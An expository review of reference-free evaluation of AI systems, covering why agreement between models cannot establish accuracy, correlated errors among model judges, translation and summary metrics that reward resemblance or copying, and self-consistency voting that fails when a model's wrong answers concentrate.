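# What evaluation scores without ground truth assume about the system being judged

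## Why agreement alone cannot reveal accuracy

Evaluators usually judge an AI system by comparing its outputs with a *reference*, a correct answer or human-written text that they already trust. Examples include the key to an exam and a professional translation of the paragraph that the system translated. Scoring is mostly routine with a reference. Without one, evaluators use a *reference-free metric*, a score that they compute from the input and the outputs alone. Such a score can work well, but only if the *judged system* (the AI model or pipeline they are scoring) makes its mistakes in a particular way.

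*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives two reasons why an evaluation may lack references, which are that they cost money and that some tasks have no ground truth. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out that people must write and check every reference, and that many tasks need several per item because the same information can be expressed equally well in many ways. For open-ended tasks, *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) notes that a handful of references can hardly cover all the acceptable outputs. Sometimes nobody available can write a reference. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) observes that people delegate some tasks out of ignorance, and the same ignorance makes it hard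 for them to grade the result. A forecast of next year's inflation cannot be checked yet because the correct answer does not exist.

Many scores are designed to work without a reference answer. In the survey by Ito and colleagues, some metrics predict the rating a human would give, using a model trained on past ratings. Others compare the output with its input, for instance by translating a translation back and checking it against the original. Others use a second model to supply a substitute reference or to grade the output directly, as a model judge does. Still others measure agreement between a model's repeated attempts, between several models, or among answers to logically related questions. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) states the intuition behind these agreement scores, that classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) are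 more likely to be correct when they agree. This is often true, but it rests on an assumption about how errors arise, which an agreement rate alone cannot confirm.

### Two models that agree on 82% of questions

Suppose two models answer the same 100 yes/no questions and agree on 82, but there is no answer key. On each of the 18 questions where they differ, exactly one model is right, because there are only two possible answers. On the other 82, they are either both right or both wrong, and we don't know how often each happens. If both are wrong on all 82, they have 18 right answers out of 200, an average accuracy of 9%. If both are right on all 82, they have 182 right answers, an average of 91%. The true average could be anywhere in that range.

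Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, an earlier paper under the same title, write the relation as an equation:

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates, and e₁₂ is the share of questions that both models get wrong. With agreement at 0.82, the average error rate is 0.09 + e₁₂. Finding that average therefore requires e₁₂, which nobody can observe without the answer key.

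If both models have the same accuracy p and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is p² and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 82% then means p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82, which has two solutions, 90% and 10%. Both fit because making every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right does not change the agreement rate. Platanios and colleagues exclude the lower solution by requiring every classifier to do better than chance.

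An evaluator can now report 90%, but only because the assumptions narrowed a range of 82 percentage points to a single number. The agreement rate cannot be used to check these assumptions, because any rate from 50% to 100% satisfies the equation for some value of p. If the two models had agreed on 70% of the questions, or on 95%, the same assumptions would have fitted equally well and produced a different accuracy.

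The range of possible average accuracies widens as two models agree more. If they agree on 60% of yes/no questions, their average accuracy is between 20% and 80%. At 82% agreement the range is 9–91%, and at complete agreement it is 0–100%. Corrada-Emmanuel builds a logic of evaluation on this asymmetry, in which any disagreement between two experts proves that they are not both perfect, while complete agreement rules out no possible accuracy.

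### When the errors overlap

To measure quality without ground truth, a score needs a *generative assumption*, a claim about how the judged system or its graders produce right and wrong answers. Equal accuracy and independent errors are two examples. A quantity is *identified* when the observed data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. In the example, 82% agreement alone does not identify the average accuracy, but adding the assumptions of independent errors, equal accuracy and better-than-chance performance does. The identified value can still be badly wrong if the assumptions are false.

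The main assumption in this field is *conditional independence*: given the true answer, one grader's mistake doesn't change the probability that another grader errs. *Error correlation* measures how much two models or graders are wrong on the same items, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. Both models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. Pairs of models with identical error rates can therefore differ tenfold in *shared error* (items that both get wrong in the same way).

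The same arithmetic shows what correlation does to the 82% example. For two models with equal error rate e and error correlation r, agreement equals 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − r). Holding agreement at 82% and taking the better-than-chance solution each time gives:

| Error correlation | Accuracy consistent with 82% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.16 | 88% |
| 0.39 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 66% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

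The middle three correlations in the table come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured how strongly errors were correlated between each pair of nine model judges and found values from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. The paper studied a different task, so the table is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual pair of models. With correlations in this range, a reported accuracy of 90% could correspond to a true accuracy anywhere from 88% down to 66%. At a correlation of 0.64, both models would be right only half the time but would still agree on most answers.

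The evidence suggests that independence is usually a poor approximation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper estimates that the panel provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one pair of models, from different companies and with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If that pattern holds, the independence assumption will become less accurate as models improve.

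Systems other than language models can also make dependent errors. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested four classifiers whose designers had worked to make their errors independent. On an index that is zero when errors are independent, the classifiers scored about 8.

### Three questions for any such score

The example suggests three questions to ask about every reference-free metric. What must be true of the judged system, or of its graders, for the score to measure quality? How much does the score change if that is not true? How could we detect the failure?

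Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, answers all three questions for a working pipeline. Four language models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies, under the same instructions, and flagged the reports that state a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a ceiling on the borrower's debt. Gun compares the models to four witnesses to an event, who are persuasive, but much less so if they all watched through the same window.

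Agreement could show that the flags are accurate only if the models had no errors in common. Gun writes each model's output as the sum of the true value, an error common to all the models, and an error specific to that model. Subtracting one model's output from another's cancels the true value and the common error, leaving only the difference between the specific errors. Every simple agreement rate is a function of that difference.

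To see how large an effect common to all the models could go undetected, Gun kept the models' extractions and changed only the rule on whether material from loan contracts attached to the reports counted. The share of reports that each model flagged, about 20 to 22% before the change, rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Correcting agreement for chance with two standard coefficients did not help, since Cohen's kappa rose and Gwet's AC1 fell for all six pairs of models.

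Two other language models, from outside the pipeline, revealed the failure by reading a sample of 420 reports in full. Among reports that none of the four models had flagged, an estimated 5% did state a limit (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%), or about 1% on a narrower definition of what counts. All 16 misses in the sample traced back to rules that the four models shared. In one of them, every model had correctly extracted a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1, but the sentence ran across a page break and each model's quotation left out the page number and header, so a validation rule that required exact quotations rejected all four records. The two readers were also language models, so their agreement is open to the same doubt. Gun ruled on the disputed cases by hand and labelled 40 clauses blind as a partial check.

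### Ranking, estimating and flagging

People use scores to decide which of two systems is better, to estimate how accurate a system is, or to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Each use requires a different assumption.

When a judge marks each answer right or wrong, its *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it marks right, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers it marks wrong. A judge that passes 90 of 100 correct answers and rejects 70 of 100 incorrect ones has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Specificity can be far lower in practice. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) found specificities of 0.04 to 0.41 when model judges graded clinical reasoning directly, so the worst judge passed 96% of the faulty reasoning.

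If the 0.9/0.7 judge marks two systems, one correct on 60% of questions and the other on 50%, it passes 66% of the first system's answers and 60% of the second's. Both figures are too high and the gap has shrunk from ten points to six, but the order is right. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that, with two possible marks, any judge that does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system ranks the systems correctly, even if nobody knows those error rates. But if the judge's specificity drops to 0.5 only for the weaker system, that system's pass rate rises to 70% and it ranks first. With three or more marks (say wrong, partly right and right), constant error rates are not enough, because two different sets of error rates can explain the same scores and imply opposite rankings.

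Actual judges do not all produce the same ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five model judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes. A rank correlation of 0.667 rather than 0.889 means that four more of the 36 pairs of systems are ordered differently from the human ranking. A majority vote of the five judges reached 0.778, which did not beat the best single judges. A high correlation can also make a judge look more useful than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that high correlation is easier to achieve when the systems differ widely in quality, while practitioners mostly need to tell a few good systems apart.

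Even if the judge's error rates are constant, the evaluator has to know their values, or at least bound them, to estimate accuracy. With a pass rate of 66%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the evaluator can recover the true accuracy of 60%. An evaluator who believed the specificity was 0.8 would get about 66% instead, and the pass rate would not reveal the mistake. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and notes that most pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb.

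Flagging individual errors is a different problem from estimating average accuracy, because a method can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular item. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, make this point about majority votes among judges, and identify items on which the judges agree but are wrong as a blind spot of many methods. Disagreement can flag an error only if the models or judges do not all make the same mistake on that item. Even then, it does not show which verdict is correct, so *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used human annotators who could not see any automatic evaluator's output.

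How often a model's consistent answers are wrong depends heavily on the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems, 50 times. Where at least 80% of the 50 answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Filtering by agreement raised the accuracy of the majority answers by about four points, from 48% on all questions to 52% on the high-agreement ones.

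*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports much more favourable results. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. These are shares of all problems, not of unanimous answers, so they are not directly comparable with Ding's 48%. In two of the six cases, the answers were correct but the grading had rejected their format. The other four were real errors, each caused by a convention or shortcut that the models shared.

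## Translation and summary scores that use a second model as the standard

Machine translation is a good place to test reference-free metrics because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human ratings of the competing systems, which anyone can compare with a metric's scores. Many of these metrics use a second model as their standard. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argued in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that any such metric is itself a text generator, and that researchers should therefore not use it to measure progress.

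### Why a metric can also translate

A translation system has two parts. One is a function that takes a source text x and a candidate translation y and returns a number for how good y is. The other is a search procedure that looks for the candidate with the highest number. A reference-free metric M is also a function of x and y that returns a number, so adding a search procedure turns it into a translation system. Its output for x is

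the y that maximises M(x, y)

A highest-scoring output exists by definition, though the search for it may be slow. A reference-based metric also needs the reference, which a system does not have while translating.

If the metric M defines quality, we already know that the best possible system is the one that outputs whatever M scores highest. The only work left is to search for that output more thoroughly. Deutsch and colleagues add that systems similar to the model inside M will get higher scores than they deserve. A translation that is better than M's own top choice cannot score above it, and will usually score lower.

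This equivalence alone doesn't prove that a metric is biased, because it holds for every function of input and output, including a perfect one. A bilingual expert who rates translations against the source also uses only x and y, and that doesn't make the ratings biased. A particular metric misleads when its highest-scoring outputs are not the best ones and the systems under test produce outputs of that kind.

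### What three metrics assume good text looks like

Prism-src uses a multilingual translation model to compute the average log-probability of the candidate's words given the source. Scores closer to zero mean more probable text. The metric assumes that a good translation is one this model would have been likely to produce.

COMET-QE turns the source text and the candidate translation into numerical vectors and uses them to predict the rating a person would give. It was trained on past human ratings, so using it assumes that features associated with high ratings in the training data also indicate quality in the output of the system being judged.

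QuestEval scores a summary by generating questions and answers from both the article and the summary, then computing the proportion of questions that a question-answering model answers correctly using the other text. In the version that Deutsch and colleagues tested, another model gives more weight to questions that reference summaries in the CNN/DailyMail news dataset would probably answer. A summary therefore counts as good if it covers what those reference summaries usually cover.

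Prism-src can score a mistranslation above a correct translation. The German sentence "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" means that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover, though "Kater" also means tomcat. When Deutsch and colleagues searched for the translation with the best Prism-src score, they got "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat", which scored −0.4. The correct human translation scored −1.6. If the logarithms are natural, the model gives each word of the mistranslation an average probability of about 67%, and each word of the correct translation about 20%. The gap was larger for "mit Mann und Maus", an idiom for using every available means. The literal "with man and mouse" scored −0.4 and the human translation −4.8.

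### Searching for high scores

Deutsch and colleagues searched for outputs that each metric scored highly, to see whether those outputs were also good. For Prism-src, they generated translations with the metric's own translation model. For COMET-QE, they took a list of candidate translations from Facebook's 2019 WMT system and kept the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, they built summaries from article sentences, each time adding the sentence that raised the score most.

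These outputs beat every competing system on the metric they were optimised for, in all the language pairs and both summary datasets. German-to-English translations reranked by COMET-QE scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best WMT entry. The optimised outputs made no matching gain on reference-based metrics, and their scores there were often average or worse. In one dataset, the summaries optimised for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with the reference.

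Nearly all the summarisers outscored the human reference summaries on QuestEval, and only one German–English system scored lower than the human translations on Prism-src. COMET-QE showed less of this bias against human writing, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations. These results count against the metrics only if the human references were better than the systems' output, which the paper treats as very likely but does not test.

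Deutsch and colleagues also used each metric's best output as a substitute reference and measured how similar every system's output was to it. Across systems, this similarity correlated strongly with the metric's scores, averaging 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. Scoring a system with one of these metrics was therefore close to measuring how much the system's output resembled the metric's own. But good translations also resemble one another, so a sound metric might produce high correlations too.

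The main gap in the evidence is that no human rated the optimised outputs, because a fair comparison would have meant rating all the other systems again. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that Agrawal and colleagues found no sign in 2021 that resemblance to Prism-src's own output distorted its ranking of systems. According to Ito and colleagues, the 2021 study suggests that a translation model can correctly rank systems that translate better than it does.

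### Scores that track copying and length

Some metrics may measure something much cruder than resemblance to a model, such as how much a summary copies from the article. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied metrics of faithfulness, which is whether the article supports everything in the summary. Copied text is usually faithful, so a metric can predict faithfulness from the amount of copying without checking the facts. They measured copying by density, the average length of the passages that a summary takes word for word from the article.

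Two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated with human ratings of individual summaries at 0.36 and 0.38, but with density at 0.59 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC.

Dialogue metrics had a similar problem. On one of three dialogue datasets, a simple combination of a reply's length and its perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model) matched human ratings better than every trained metric, even though neither length nor perplexity depends on the preceding conversation.

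A moderate correlation on individual texts can hide a failure to rank systems. Durmus and colleagues counted how often each metric picked the more faithful of two summarisers, first over all pairs and then only among systems that were faithful but copied little, as the best systems of the time did:

| Metric | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
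| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Random guessing would get 50%. The full set contains many easy comparisons, where the system that copies more is also more faithful. Density hardly varies among the better systems, so it fails there, as do the metrics that track it. Durmus and colleagues built the metric in the last row by training a model to judge faithfulness while making density hard to predict from the model's internal representation. This metric is clearly better, but 59% is not far above chance, and the restricted group contains few pairs because it is drawn from only 16 summarisers.

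### When references are worse than no reference

Later work reported better results for reference-free metrics. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, compared three of them with five reference-based metrics on summaries, dialogue and text written from structured data. A reference-free metric had the highest correlation with human ratings in 16 of 17 comparisons. For the coherence of news summaries in one dataset, the best reference-free metric had a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.22 for the best reference-based metric. When the researchers shuffled a summary's sentences, metrics that count shared words often gave the same score.

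The advantage was less reliable in dialogue. On one dataset, two of the three reference-free metrics had almost no correlation with human ratings of coherence (0.05 and 0.01), compared with 0.26 for the best reference-based metric. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a conversation allows too many good replies for the underlying model to cover. They also found that reference-free metrics matched human ratings less well as system quality rose. Their correlations are for individual texts, so they are open to the objection that Durmus and colleagues raised.

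Human reference translations have also become a weaker standard as systems have improved. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. For English to Russian, raters gave the human translation 70.5 out of 100 and the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4. Some of this may reflect the raters' taste in style.

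Metrics that depend on a reference work less well when the reference is poor. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared five language pairs with excellent references and three with weak ones. chrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference, had a correlation 0.15 lower on the pairs with weak references. The ten metrics that did relatively best on those pairs were all reference-free, with gains of 0.11 to 0.20.

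### Translation quality estimation in 2025

Translation researchers usually call scoring without references "quality estimation". By 2025, a suitably prompted general-purpose language model could do this better than most specialised metrics, at least for ranking systems. Lavie and colleagues measured how closely each metric's comparisons of systems, and its confidence in them, matched those of human raters. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 without references, ahead of every reference-based metric, including chrF at 0.789.

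The order reversed for comparing translations of the same passage, with chrF scoring 0.554 and GPT-4.1 scoring 0.489. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they note that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years. An evaluator could therefore reasonably trust GPT-4.1 to choose between two systems but not between two translations of one passage.

The approach behind Prism-src did badly at ranking systems. An entry called UvA-MT used the average likelihood of a translation under a version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and scored 0.466. A control metric that uses only the source text, and so cannot distinguish one translation from another, scored 0.509. The same Gemma model was also an entry in the translation contest, so UvA-MT was scoring its own model's translations along with the others. COMETKiwi22, a successor to COMET-QE, scored only 0.526.

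### When developers tune systems to the metric

Deutsch and colleagues (2022) had to search for outputs that exploit a metric. Developers now do something similar routinely when they use metrics to filter a translation system's training data, reward the model during training, or choose among its candidate translations. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting distortion "metric interference".

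In one experiment, a model wrote 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English passage. The system then selected one using COMET, a reference-based relative of COMET-QE, with the other candidates as substitute references. Its COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while its chrF score fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Ordinarily, when a new system gains over one COMET point, people prefer it more than 90% of the time. A system can therefore be tuned to a metric even when the final score uses a real reference.

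The translations may still have improved. Earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen in this way to those from ordinary decoding, and Pombal and colleagues note that chrF may be biased against such translations. It is safer to conclude that COMET overstates the gain. Model judges had the same problem. When a judge called Prometheus 2 chose the translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell by 0.8 points. Model judges may also favour output from their own model family.

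The usual precaution is to choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with others. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) chose with one quality-estimation model, then evaluated with five reference-based metrics and, for English–Japanese, human raters. Pombal and colleagues warn that another metric may not be independent enough, because most have similar training data and designs. For example, choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF. They propose using several other metrics' scores to predict what a metric's score would have been without interference. This slightly raised agreement with human rankings in comparisons among the strongest systems, from 0.678 to 0.685.

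The WMT organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the contest's entries by automatic scores and warned that this might favour systems that rerank their outputs with metrics. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had used two metrics, XCOMET and GEMBA, as training signals, and the ranking included versions of both. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair.

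Human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT lower in most pairs. From English to Icelandic, it came fifth with a score of 63.2 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for the human translation. From English to Egyptian Arabic, it scored 3.2, compared with 78.5. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss because they usually aren't told the target language. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still in the top group for ten language pairs among the small, open models, which competed in their own category.

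Lavie and colleagues estimated the effect of tuning on the metrics by repeating their analysis with only those systems whose developers were unlikely to have used metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table shows how well related metrics ranked systems with and without a reference:

| Metric | All systems, no reference | All systems, reference | Untuned systems, no reference | Untuned systems, reference |
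|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (uses OpenAI's o3) | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.840 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.749 |
| COMETKiwi22 and COMET22 | 0.526 | 0.709 | 0.551 | 0.770 |

For MetricX-25, nearly all the benefit of a reference disappears when the tuned systems are removed. This suggests that the reference mainly protected the metric against tuning, although the two sets of systems also differ in other ways. TASER hardly changes, perhaps because few developers had tuned against it. The COMET metrics still gain a lot from a reference, so tuning cannot fully explain COMETKiwi22's weakness.

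WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system in the 2026 contest except obviously bad outliers, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones to drop. For the accompanying test of metrics, WMT (2026) also planned to use machine translations as references, after human correction, automatic selection or both. Even a reference-based metric would then compare each system's output with that of a second model.

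## Agreement among a model's repeated answers

An evaluator without a reference can also use the judged model's own answers as the standard, by asking the model the same question many times and measuring how often the answers match. Answers to an identically worded question can differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Self-agreement* is the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten answers are "Paris", self-agreement is 0.7.

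### Voting and semantic entropy

Researchers first used repeated answers to improve a model's results, not to grade them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to work through each problem in writing before answering. They sampled 40 solutions per problem, ignored the working and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When the model always chose the most probable next word, it answered 40 miles. Two of the sampled solutions used different reasoning to reach the correct answer, 25 miles.

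Wang and colleagues call this method self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. They also found that self-agreement on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Developers now also use agreement as a signal of confidence. Ding lists systems that use it to decide which answers to accept, how many samples to draw, and when to pass a question to a more expensive model.

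Voting works best when answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or option letters. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead of words. They sample ten answers to a question, then ask a language model whether each answer implies the other. Two answers belong to the same group only if the implication holds in both directions. The last step is to compute how widely the answers spread over the groups:

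semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The main version of the method also weights answers by their probability under the model. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all differ in meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording.

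The result depends on how the method groups answers by meaning. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method treated these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

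### When the errors fall on one answer

Both methods assume that correct answers to a question agree and that wrong answers differ from one another. Correct answers agree by definition if the question has only one, but the assumption that wrong answers differ is an empirical claim about the system being judged.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors spread evenly over six wrong answers, each comes up 10% of the time. With enough samples, the vote is right and self-agreement is 0.4. If the errors all fall on one wrong answer, that answer comes up 60% of the time. The vote is then wrong and self-agreement is 0.6, so the wrong result gets the higher score. Semantic entropy fails in the same way. It is 1.75 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, which makes the model look more certain when the vote is wrong.

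Between these extremes, the result depends on how many of the errors fall on the most common wrong answer:

| Share of errors on the most common wrong answer | Result of the vote | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Right | 0.40 |
| 50% | Right | 0.40 |
| 75% | Wrong | 0.45 |
| 100% | Wrong | 0.60 |

If p is the model's accuracy on the question and c is the share in the first column, the vote is right when p is greater than c(1 − p). The vote fails once c exceeds two thirds at 40% accuracy, or a quarter at 20% accuracy. Above 50% accuracy, the vote is right however the errors are distributed.

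Drawing more samples does not help if the most common answer is wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three samples is right 35% of the time, and a vote of 64 about 5%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models from 2024 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. These figures are close to the share of questions on which the vote was wrong (63% and 69%), so they mainly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the total gain on some questions was larger than the total loss on others.

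The result for self-agreement is more worrying. On the questions where self-agreement was highest, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama did worse on these questions than on those where its answers agreed least.

### Do wrong answers scatter?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They compared three GPT-4.1 models' repeated answers with those of simulated models that had the same accuracy on each question but spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a US school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. When the vote was wrong, the simulations reproduced only 34–55% of the real models' agreement. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the paper's figures imply an average self-agreement of about 87%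 in wrong votes, compared with roughly 38% if errors were spread evenly.

In a second simulation, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the model gives some wrong answers to each question more often than others, and that it draws from these wrong answers independently on each run. They estimated the frequencies from other runs on the same question. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five newer open models, including Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma 4 31B, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. Four of those five models answered at most about 5% of the AIME questions correctly, so the GPQA results are more informative.

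Sampling a model more times gives a better estimate of which answer it produces most often, but no new evidence about whether that answer is correct.

### An audit of 265,000 answers

The GPT-4.1 data come from Ding, who pooled 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected for an assignment. In every group of runs, self-agreement was positively correlated with whether the majority answer was correct, but the rank correlations were only 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. One likely reason they were mostly higher on AIME is that two wrong answers rarely match by chance when there are a thousand possible answers, but easily can when there are four, as on GPQA.

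The GPQA results show that the most self-consistent model was not the most accurate:

| Model | Average self-agreement | Majority answer correct | Correlation | Wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 48% |

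GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries, so agreement could hardly separate its good answers from its bad ones. On 28% of the GPQA questions, it was confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, even though each person wrote their own prompt.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the answer options rather than on the science. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, shuffled the options twice, and sampled 50 answers under each order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% in the original order to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The majority answer kept the same content under all three orders for only 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's questions and 56% of GPT-4.1's. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Repeated sampling with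 the options in a fixed order cannot reveal such a bias, because the bias affects every sample.

The 48% error rate may not apply to other models, for several reasons. The course participants did not record which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with dated versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again had higher self-agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82) and the same accuracy, but the difference in correlation was not statistically significant. Some GPQA questions also seem to have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the count of confident errors.

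The GPT-4.1 models are also old and were not trained to reason at length before answering. In a small check on newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions. Evaluators therefore have to measure the error rate at a given level of agreement separately for each model, which requires reference answers.

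### Turning reasoning on and off

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examines what reasoning does to errors by comparing Qwen3's answers with and without a long chain of reasoning. Qwen3 is an open model that can answer either way from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in training data and size. The main comparison covers two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question.

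To measure whether errors scatter, Althoubi uses a "collision index", the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples for the question, nₐ is the number of those that give a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six samples are wrong, and four give 12 and two give 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 0 if all six differed and 1 if they all matched.

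Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's index rose from 0.30 to 0.49, and its number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. Reasoning makes the model more accurate, so the questions it still gets wrong might be ones with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi kept only questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left. Several of the individual differences are not statistically significant, so the evidence is their consistent direction.

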